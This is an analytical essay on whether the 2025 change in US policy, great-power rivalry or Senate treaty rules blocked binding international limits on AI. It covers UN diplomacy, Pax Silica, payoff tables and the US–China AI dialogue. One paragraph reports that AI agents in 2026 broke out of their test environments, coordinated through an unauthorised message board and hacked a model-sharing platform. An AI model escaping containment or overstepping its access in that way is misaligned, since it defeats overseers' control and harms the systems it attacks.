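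On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The next day the United States stayed away from the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of any future global agreement on handling AI disasters.

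CSIS gives several reasons for the change. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized "burdensome regulations" and Chinese influence in international bodies. Officials preferred to spread American standards by selling American technology. They also doubted the danger, and Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". A government that does not believe in a risk has little reason to negotiate limits to reduce it, so in this respect at least, the election probably changed what the United States wanted.

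But the administration did not always obstruct when it could. In August 2025, the General Assembly approved both the Dialogue and the scientific panel by consensus, although the United States could have demanded a vote.

A year later, on 22 September 2026, Trump himself rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, less than an hour after Guterres had asked the General Assembly for more oversight of it. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, adds that Trump likened people who fear AI to those who warn about climate change. Trump also promised that the Justice Department would watch AI closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

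Trump's tone softened somewhat in November. Early that month, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The second remark is hard to reconcile with support for a binding international ban.

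Even so, the administration did not refuse every agreement. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) lists a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among that September's developments. The administration would hardly have made such a deal with its main rival if the policy turn had stopped all progress towards limits.

### Attempts to influence other governments

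American officials also tried to persuade other governments to take their side. Vance's speech in Paris was partly a rebuke to Europe. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios urged countries to reject attempts at global governance. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also lists what the United States offered, including export finance, a new fund at the World Bank and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps.

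At the same summit, India joined Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative dating from December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and critical minerals. The two governments also signed a statement on "AI opportunity". They aimed to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation", according to a post by the US official Jacob Helberg that the Lokmat Times quotes.

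The same phrase appears in the joint statement that the United States and 34 other countries signed at a Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026. The full text, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, supports regulation that helps companies test and deploy AI. It neither sets nor opposes limits on AI, and nothing in it prevents a signatory from supporting or joining another agreement, such as a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons.

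American officials gave the statement a more hostile meaning when they presented it. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, as saying that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN or in China's new World AI Cooperation Organization. That goes beyond refusing to join, since he was telling other governments that those bodies should not govern AI.

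The clearest sign of pressure is a draft letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (Reuters, 2026) reports that countries would lose their place in the American-led coalition if they also joined China's framework. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, quotes more of the draft, in which State Department officials wrote that a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

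The letter may never have been sent. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the draft had no date and that the department would not comment on it. The letter appears to have been prompted by Kazakhstan, a source of critical minerals and the only country known to have joined both groups. It was therefore aimed at a Chinese organisation that had not proposed any red lines. Officials could stretch the phrase "duplicative initiatives" to cover a treaty on AI limits, but no report indicates that they have.

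This, together with the American votes against UN resolutions on military AI, amounts to a campaign against global governance of AI in general. It would probably have made an agreement on red lines harder to reach. There is no public evidence yet that the United States threatened a government for supporting such an agreement.

### Did other governments follow?

Some governments became less keen on regulating AI after January 2025. Whether the US policy turn caused this depends on when each government began to change course, what domestic reasons it had, and whether it gave up anything resembling a red line.

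#### Britain

Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, although it had hosted the first AI summit fifteen months earlier. The two governments objected to the text for nearly opposite reasons, which suggests that Britain was not simply imitating the United States. Washington disliked the prospect of more regulation. The British government complained publicly that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions of national security. A British government source also objected to wording that Britain had been unable to amend, according to a Reuters report that PYMNTS, a business news site, summarises.

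Governments do not always give their real reasons, and Britain wanted good relations with the new president. Stronger evidence of American influence came later that month, when the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed an AI bill to align themselves with the Trump administration. The bill would have required companies to submit their most advanced models for government testing. The turn seems to have directly affected an ally in this case, although the Labour government was also anxious to attract investment and might have delayed the bill anyway.

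Neither decision removed a prohibition, and a British signature would only have added one more endorsement of the Paris statement's aims. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that the statement called for accessible, ethical and safe AI and for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues".

#### The European Union

Tanner and colleagues report that the EU later postponed its AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems by 16 months. These systems include those that employers use to select job applicants. The Act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August 2026.

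The United States was certainly applying pressure. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies, and the European Commission proposed the delay that November. But Europeans had begun to worry about the cost of their rules before Trump returned to office. In September 2024, Mario Draghi criticised the burden of EU technology regulation in a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. On 10 February 2025, the day before Vance spoke in Paris, Emmanuel Macron said that France needed to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". The same day, the commissioner responsible for technology, Henna Virkkunen, complained of "too much overlapping regulation", according to the technology site eWeek. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late.

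These domestic causes would probably have produced some delay on their own. American pressure may have lengthened the delay or made it easier for its supporters to win the argument. The delay did not affect the AI Act's prohibitions, which are the part of the Act that most resembles a set of red lines. The prohibitions, including those on social scoring and some kinds of manipulation, have applied since 2 February 2025. They bind governments and companies within the EU, and the EU has kept them despite the US policy turn.

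#### India and the members of Pax Silica

India's agreement with the United States is weak evidence that India changed its mind. In March 2024, with Biden still in office, the Indian government told companies to obtain permission before releasing untested AI models, then withdrew the requirement within weeks after industry complaints. The government already leaned towards light regulation, and the partnership also gave India access to American technology and investment.

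Material interests probably also explain why many of the coalition's other members joined. Members of Pax Silica can take part in shared investment projects, and some sell minerals or make chip equipment. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused, which suggests that joining required little of members.

Membership of Pax Silica, which meant accepting American terms on supply chains, has not stopped European governments from asking for stricter rules. Tanner and colleagues list the EU and the Netherlands among those that joined in June 2026. That September, the Dutch government and the European Commission joined the call for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, even though Washington opposed such testing.

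#### Governments that moved the other way

Many governments became more interested in limits after the turn. At the Security Council in September 2025, the United States alone opposed UN work on AI, according to CSIS. A year later, leaders raised AI in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly, up from five speeches four years earlier. France used its Security Council presidency to hold the council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, the Center on International Cooperation reports.

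*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its allies as "lonely" and contrasts Trump's position even with Xi's. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. CSIS argues that China saw the UN as a way to weaken American leadership and improve its own image, especially while the United States was withdrawing. If the United States had been more cooperative, China might therefore have been less enthusiastic about the UN but more willing to deal with Washington directly.

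The turn clearly ended American support for much of this work, and it probably influenced Britain. It does not seem to have drawn most governments away from AI governance. Those who wanted limits kept asking for them, but lacked the participation of the country that mattered most. The argument therefore depends more heavily on the first premise, because the damage came from the American absence and imitation by other governments added only a little.

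### The objection that none of this was a ban

Critics can point out that the United States did not abandon any binding international prohibition in 2025. The order that Trump revoked required companies to report to the US government, and the Paris statement listed broad aims. The safety institutes tested models and published statements, and the Global Dialogue was a discussion forum that excluded military uses of AI. Two more years of these efforts would have produced more tests, meetings and declarations.

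People who blame the turn can answer that treaties develop from non-binding work. The 1985 guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents did not bind anybody either, but without them governments could hardly have agreed on a convention five months after Chernobyl. On this view, Biden's officials were doing the preparatory work for a treaty on AI, and the turn mattered because that work stopped just before governments needed it.

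The events of 2026 make this argument more persuasive than it would have been a year earlier. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center on International Cooperation describes the incident as part of the background to the Security Council's meeting in September. Scares of this kind can turn voluntary commitments into law. If Harris had been president, she would have had a working network of safety institutes when it happened, and her administration would not have told the UN that global governance was unacceptable.

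Governments would most likely still not have agreed to a red line. After Chernobyl, they agreed to warn one another about accidents but not to close any kind of reactor, although they knew far more about reactors than anyone now knows about controlling AI agents. The equivalent for AI would have been a treaty on reporting incidents, and even the Trump administration made a narrow deal with China on that subject. To agree on a ban within five months, governments would also have had to settle which behaviour to forbid and how to test for it, and their officials had not started to negotiate either question when Biden left office.

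## The argument that rivalry and economics had already settled the outcome

Some people think it hardly matters what Biden's officials had prepared, because no American president could have obtained a ban. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Each leading power fears that if it holds back, the other will gain an advantage.
2. AI is too valuable economically for governments to accept prohibitions.
3. Both conditions existed before 2025 and constrain presidents of either party.
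4. Together they are enough to prevent a binding agreement.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Rivalry and money could make an agreement difficult under every president without making it impossible, and in that case a change of president could still have decided whether there was one.

### Why each power might choose to race

McBride and Thierer write that if the United States accepts new limits on its AI industry, other nations will use the opportunity to catch up or even pull ahead. A Chinese strategist could likewise argue that the United States would take advantage of any limits China accepted.

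Suppose the two countries are each deciding whether to observe a ban on some dangerous kind of AI system ("restrain") or build the system anyway ("race"). The numbers in each cell are invented, with the first showing the outcome's value to the United States and the second its value to China.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

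If China restrains, the United States gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both countries race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had observed a ban. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty does not change the payoffs by itself, so each country would still have a reason to sign and then cheat.

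### What could make restraint the better choice

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that rivals are more likely to cooperate if each loses less when the other cheats. Verification can reduce that loss. Suppose each country has a 50% chance of catching the other soon after it starts to cheat, and responds by racing too. A cheater then gets 4 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by observing the ban. With these numbers, cheating is worse than complying once the chance of detection exceeds one third.

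A country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. If inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting cheating, each country should restrain itself only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If they have an 80% chance, each should restrain itself as long as it thinks the chance that the other will do so is more than one in eight. Inspectors can therefore make a treaty workable even if they miss some cheating.

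A shared fear of disaster can also change the best choice. Suppose each country that races adds to the risk of an accident that would hurt both, and that this added risk lowers each country's payoff by 1.5 on average. Alternatively, the risk might be just as high with one country racing as with two. The next table gives one country's payoffs in each case.

| Assumption | Both restrain | Only this country restrains | Only this country races | Both race |
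|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detection or shared danger | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 50% chance of detection | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Each racer adds to the danger | 3 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| One racer brings the whole danger | 3 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

If each country that races adds to the danger, each does better by holding back whatever the other does, and neither needs inspectors. But if one country racing is enough to create all of the danger, the other gains nothing by holding back, so agreement again depends on trust. Both countries also have to believe in the danger. If only the American government does, China's payoffs stay as they are in the first row, and China races.

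McBride and Thierer's argument fits the first row. They cite research suggesting that AI is unlikely to lead to new biological or nuclear threats, and they doubt that anyone could detect cheating. They point out that nuclear weapons often require components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move, whereas inspectors of AI systems would probably need access to companies' models, data and code. The first AI safety institutes had trouble getting early access to models even from friendly companies.

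Access has improved since they wrote, as more American developers have agreed to government testing. American nuclear laboratories have been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. But these companies gave access to their own government, which is very different from letting Chinese inspectors in. Under Trump's June 2026 order, even the benchmark that determines which models need special evaluation is classified, and Washington could hardly ask Beijing to respect a threshold it would not disclose.

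Fear has grown as well. Officials explored reviving US-Chinese talks in May 2026 because Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, had alarmed both governments, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Sullivan says there that the Trump team had earlier been "far more laissez-faire" and had not seemed interested in the dialogue. This shift fits the table's prediction of how governments would move as they came to fear the same thing, but they only got as far as talking.

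### Would governments give up valuable AI?

How much companies and countries would lose from a ban depends on what it forbids. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the UN Security Council that governments start with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). No legitimate company would lose money from that ban. Companies and countries would give up much more under a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, because such systems might give one of them a lasting lead.

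Companies do not all want the same thing either. Amodei also wanted governments to build ways of verifying each other's commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council that his company had slowed development before and would do so again. Both companies may have commercial motives, since Roytburg notes that well-funded companies could most easily meet the safety requirements they propose. Still, two of the companies with the most to lose were asking governments for shared rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that business interests make any limit impossible.

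Governments have banned profitable products before. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and they later agreed to phase them out. Manufacturers were developing substitutes they could sell instead. No substitute could replace advanced AI as a whole, but companies might be able to sell useful systems that cannot copy themselves.

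Economic interests also make some countries without leading AI companies wary of limits. At the Security Council, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Such a country would lose no profits under a ban on advanced systems, but it might fear being kept permanently behind, whoever was US president.

The second premise therefore holds for the bans with the highest economic costs, but not for bans in general. If governments failed to agree even on a ban with low economic costs, they must have had reasons other than cost.

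### Continuity between Biden and Trump

Both administrations wanted to stay ahead of China in AI. Biden imposed export controls to preserve a large lead in advanced chips. Accepting the Democratic nomination in August 2024, Harris promised that the United States would lead the world in AI and that "America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century". She would have been unlikely to begin her presidency with an offer that Americans might see as giving up that lead.

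Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) describes a White House memo from April 2026, a few weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. American companies suspected that Chinese developers were using thousands of fake accounts to collect those answers. A Harris administration would presumably have heard the same complaints from the same companies.

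Trump did change how the United States competed, which shows that rivalry allowed more than one American policy, at least on chips. He dropped Biden's rule on worldwide chip exports, and in December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive joined the president's plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska on the way to the May 2026 summit, according to Fudan University. But export controls remained, and in September Xi was still asking for them to be loosened.

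Chinese suspicion also lasted from one administration to the next. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that in 2024 Beijing saw AI talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington treated them more as a specialised channel for managing risk. Asia Times reports that before the September 2026 summit, Chinese state media and commentators maintained that the Americans wanted to talk because they feared losing the AI race. These commentators and outlets expected tighter controls to follow.

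The evidence for the third premise is therefore good on rivalry but weaker on beliefs about danger. Those beliefs affect the payoffs as much as rivalry does, and the 2024 election probably changed them on the American side.

### What other governments did without Washington

When the United States was absent or outvoted, other governments mostly issued statements and set up institutions instead of moving towards binding limits. American opposition was therefore probably not the only obstacle.

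On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The six governments chose a voluntary text even though no American official was there to veto a stronger one.

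In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the members of its scientific panel on AI, over strong American objections (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The majority overruled the United States, but only to appoint scientists. The resolution that set up the panel and the Global Dialogue had asked for "common understandings on priority areas", not for prohibitions (UN General Assembly, 2025).

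#### The committee vote of November 2026

Later that year, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development matters, voted on a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The result was 79 in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions, according to the UN's press release of 25 November, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian news reports put the abstentions at 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

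The Russian draft resolution affirmed the UN's central role in discussions of AI and called for technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and a narrower digital divide, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report from a Russian legal news agency. The draft was not about limits on AI. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) adds that it excluded military AI and that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

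Opponents objected to the draft for different reasons. The United States complained that it favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process's substantive discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Norway also voted no, but Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, names it as a leader of that September's call for mandatory testing of advanced models, so voting against the draft clearly did not mean opposing restrictions on AI.

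So we cannot conclude from the vote that governments rejected binding limits. It is evidence against the idea that the United States alone divided an otherwise united world, because the EU and several other supporters of AI regulation had their own disagreements with the majority. Many countries wanted the UN to help them obtain AI. A Harris administration would probably also have voted against a Russian text co-sponsored by North Korea.

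#### Did they hold back because of Washington?

These governments may have done so little because the United States was not taking part. A ban on some kinds of advanced AI system would achieve little without the United States, so France and Canada had little reason to spend years negotiating one. If so, their caution was partly a result of American policy and is not independent evidence that rivalry and economics were enough to prevent binding limits.

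This excuse is weaker for bans on uses such as social scoring, because those bans do not depend on American participation. Some governments also resist limits for reasons unrelated to Trump. According to the United Nations, France voted against the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. France has its own nuclear weapons and had already promised to leave decisions about their use to humans.

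### What limits has China offered to accept?

China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, supported by the US, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. Fu also supported a possible General Assembly resolution on military AI and criticised proposed American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. Mills describes another Chinese text, the "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026, which calls for cooperation on open-source AI and a larger role for developing countries in making the rules.

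China's clearest offer of a binding limit came in April 2018, when its delegation in Geneva said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The delegation specified that the ban should cover only their use, so armies could still develop and make them. China also defined such weapons narrowly, so the protocol would have restricted China little.

On civilian AI, Xi said at the White House on 24 September 2026 that AI development should always remain "under human control", but he did not propose a treaty to enforce that principle. Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. Trump had an obvious interest in claiming China's agreement, but China had also not joined that month's declaration in favour of mandatory testing. It has not publicly offered to open its companies' models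 to foreign inspectors.

The United States has never made China a serious proposal for a binding limit on AI development, so China's response is untested. Chinese officials would probably have refused an expensive ban, but they might have accepted a narrow one in return for looser chip controls.

### The agreement between Trump and Xi

Neither explanation easily accounts for the Trump administration's dealings with China. The administration abandoned Biden's AI talks and later revived them while the two countries were still accusing each other of bad faith.

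China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but Washington issued no matching statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first talks in New York that September. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, describes the meeting as the first official US-Chinese talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. Xi then visited Washington, and the White House published the results late on 25 September.

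According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two governments agreed to

- create a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting by November;
- set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents; and
- refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

China's statement also mentioned the dialogue and the incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither country promised not to build or use anything.

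Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements a week later still left out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert.

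The most notable result from Shenzhen was verbal. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This sounds broader than Biden and Xi's statement in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Read literally, it might even rule out autonomous weapons. But American diplomats in Geneva were opposing a binding protocol on those weapons that same week, so they presumably did not read it that way. A commander who sends out a drone and lets it choose a target is still "involved" in some sense. A Treasury secretary's account in a television interview also does not create a binding agreement.

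Even so, the Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI, has obtained about as much from China as Biden did, and arguably more. People who blame the 2025 policy change can say that Trump merely resumed work he should never have interrupted. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue. But part of that gap fell under Biden, whose officials held no second round in the eight months after the first.

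#### A shortage of officials who could carry out a deal

Asia Society explains the slow progress more by an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments than by hostility: the people who know how to test advanced models cannot stop a company from releasing one, and the officials with more power lack the technical knowledge. In the United States, the testing centre relies on voluntary arrangements with companies. In April 2026, the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because of his earlier work at Anthropic. China has no clearly empowered body for evaluating the risks of the most advanced models either.

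Asia Society believes that Biden's Geneva channel lapsed mainly because it was run by generalist diplomats and White House staff, who had no institutions behind them with technical capacity and authority over advanced models. It accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental. It expects one or two years of work in the new dialogue to lead to technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms-control treaty.

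If this is right, ending the rivalry would not have produced a treaty quickly, because neither side had the institutions to carry one out. But governments can build institutions much faster than they can end a rivalry. A Harris administration would probably have given the testing centre more stable leadership, and two more years might have given it officials who could negotiate a technical agreement with China. The 2025 policy change may therefore have removed something useful, even if no ban was near.

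### Is the race a fact or a choice?

Leaders often talk about an AI race as if it were outside their control. The political scientist Alexander Wendt criticised a similar habit in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992). He argued that the absence of a world government does not by itself make states enemies, because they learn to treat each other as threats through their interactions and could in principle learn not to. Americans, for example, do not fear Britain's nuclear weapons, although these could do the United States enormous damage.

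Neither an American president nor Xi could end the rivalry by declaring it over, because each has to plan for what the other can do. China would not have scaled back its AI industry just because Harris had won. But leaders do choose how to compete. Trump chose to sell chips that Biden would have withheld, and his administration dropped the AI talks and then revived them. The rivalry continued throughout, so it cannot explain by itself why American policy changed twice. A new fear of powerful models explains the second change better.

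The United States and the Soviet Union also limited some of their weapons during the Cold War, so rivalry does not always prevent binding agreements. An advocate of the structural argument can answer that satellites let each side count the other's missiles, whereas nobody can count dangerous AI systems from orbit. This reply is reasonable, but it makes verification the obstacle, and engineers might be able to improve verification.

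The argument can also become too flexible. If the two governments refuse to talk, rivalry explains it. If they do talk, they give up nothing by talking, and if they sign a declaration, it is not binding. An account that would fit all of these outcomes does not explain why one of them happened. A better version would predict that rivals will accept binding limits if they give up little or can easily verify compliance, and will otherwise reject them. This fits both the absence of a ban on self-improving AI and the modest terms that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026.

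The argument does not fit nuclear weapons very well. The United States and China both say that humans should decide whether to use them, and they give up little by keeping that promise. If China broke it, the United States would gain nothing by handing its own launch decisions to a machine, so the usual fear of being the only side to show restraint hardly applies. Rivalry and economic value do not explain why neither Biden nor Trump turned this promise into a treaty.

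## How the Senate and changes of president affected earlier treaties

American politics may partly explain why there are no binding international limits on AI. A president needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and a successor can abandon an unfinished one. Past treaties suggest that a willing president could have committed the United States to a narrow limit on AI, perhaps without Senate approval, but would have needed the votes of about 20 Republican senators for a broader one. They also suggest that a change of president usually affects whether the United States joins a treaty more than whether the treaty exists.

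### The two-thirds rule and the ways around it

After signing a treaty, the president sends it to the Senate. The president can ratify it only if the Senate passes a resolution giving its "advice and consent". The resolution needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). That means 67 votes if all 100 senators attend.

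The Senate can attach conditions when it approves a treaty, and a president who rejects them cannot ratify it, as Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*. The Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Under one of them, samples that inspectors collected in the United States could not be sent to foreign laboratories. Senators would probably be at least as protective of the inner workings of American AI models.

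Most US international agreements do not go through this procedure. Treaties account for less than 7% of those made since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*. The rest are executive agreements, which also bind the United States under international law.

Congress can approve an executive agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, but the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, only seven fewer than a treaty needs. Richard Nixon used this method in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union that limited missile launchers. The Justice Department concluded in its opinion *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States’ Obligations* (1996) that Congress could even authorise a president to change an existing arms control treaty this way. The method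 is attractive for AI because a single law could both approve an agreement and impose its rules on companies.

A president can also make some agreements alone. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013 without a vote in Congress, because existing American law was enough to carry it out. A president could probably have made a binding promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control in a similar way, since American policy already required that control.

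Other red lines would have been harder to agree on this way. The U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* section on arms control requires a treaty or new legislation for commitments that limit American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". This requirement would surely apply to a ban on autonomous weapons. It arguably would not apply to a promise about launch decisions, because the United States would keep the same missiles, but a hostile senator could disagree.

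The difficulty with a ban on self-replicating AI would be enforcing it. The president could promise other governments that American companies would not build such systems, but would need legal authority to stop them. Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report their safety tests. A court might not have let him use the same law to forbid a whole kind of AI system. If Congress then refused to pass a new law, the United States could break the agreement.

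Agreements that a president makes alone are also easy to leave. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered another withdrawal on his first day back in office. Senate approval gives only partial protection, since George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without a vote in Congress. Still, China would have had good reason to ask for Senate approval before giving up anything valuable.

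### How senators have voted

Democratic presidents asked the Senate to approve all five treaties in this table.

| Treaty | Date of vote | For | Against | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1997 | 74 | 26 | 29 (53%) |
| Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty | October 1999 | 48 | 51 | 4 (7%) |
| New START (US and Russian nuclear arsenals) | December 2010 | 71 | 26 | 13 (31%) |
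| Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | December 2012 | 61 | 38 | 8 (17%) |
| Kigali Amendment (refrigerant gases) | September 2022 | 69 | 27 | 21 (42%) |

The Senate held the chemical weapons vote, which ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51* breaks down by party, under Bill Clinton. But his Republican predecessor, George H. W. Bush, had signed the convention in his last week in office, and the American chemical industry supported it. The change of president did not stop the treaty, although the Senate approved it more than four years after Bush signed it.

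The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have outlawed all nuclear explosions. Clinton sent it to the Senate in September 1997. Republican leaders waited two years to schedule a vote, then gave less than two weeks' notice. It was the first security treaty the Senate had rejected since the Treaty of Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*.

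American military leaders and nearly every former Republican secretary of state and defence supported New START. Few people expected a fight over it, but Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START* reports that the 13 Republicans who voted yes had to defy their party's leaders. After Republicans gained seats in the 2010 midterm elections, a Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up". Obama promised more money for the nuclear weapons complex, and the Senate approved the treaty.

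The Senate's rejection of the disabilities convention suggests that even an undemanding AI treaty might not have passed easily. The convention's supporters stressed that it required no changes to American law, according to the Press Herald, yet ProPublica's *Senate Vote 219* shows that it fell five votes short. Three months earlier, 36 Republican senators had promised to oppose any treaty, whatever its subject, in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. A treaty on human control of nuclear weapons would have required just as little of the United States, and senators might have blocked it for reasons equally unrelated to its content.

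The Kigali Amendment is a more hopeful precedent. It extends the Montreal Protocol to a group of gases that warm the climate. Obama's officials negotiated it, Trump never sent it to the Senate, and Biden did. American manufacturers wanted it because they were ready to sell the replacements, and Congress had passed a law in 2020 to phase down the gases at home. Republicans were evidently willing to support a Democrat's treaty when businesses wanted it and it added little to domestic law.

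Republican presidents have had an easier time getting arms control treaties through the Senate. The Senate approved Ronald Reagan's treaty on medium-range missiles by 93 to 5 in 1988 and George W. Bush's treaty on nuclear warheads by 95 to 0 in 2003. Most Democratic senators support arms control whoever is president, so a Republican president mainly has to persuade Republicans. If Trump wanted an AI treaty, he might be able to ratify one that Harris could not have.

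### The Senate that Harris would have faced

Republicans won a 53–47 Senate majority in 2024, according to Raw Story's *Red-state revolt hands Democrats the Senate and full control of Congress* (2026). If Harris had won, she would have needed 20 Republican votes to approve a treaty, even with every Democrat on her side. That is 38% of Republican senators, a larger share than Obama won for New START but a smaller one than Biden won for the Kigali Amendment. More support for Harris might also have re-elected Bob Casey, the Pennsylvania Democrat who lost by about 0.2 percentage points, but she would still have needed 19 Republicans. Republican leaders could also have refused to hold a vote.

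From January 2027, Democrats and their allies will hold 56 seats, as Altimari and Lesniewski (2026) report in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*. A treaty would then need only 11 Republicans. But Democrats made those gains in a midterm election under Trump. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so Harris would probably have had fewer allies in the Senate after 2026.

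### What Congress has done about AI

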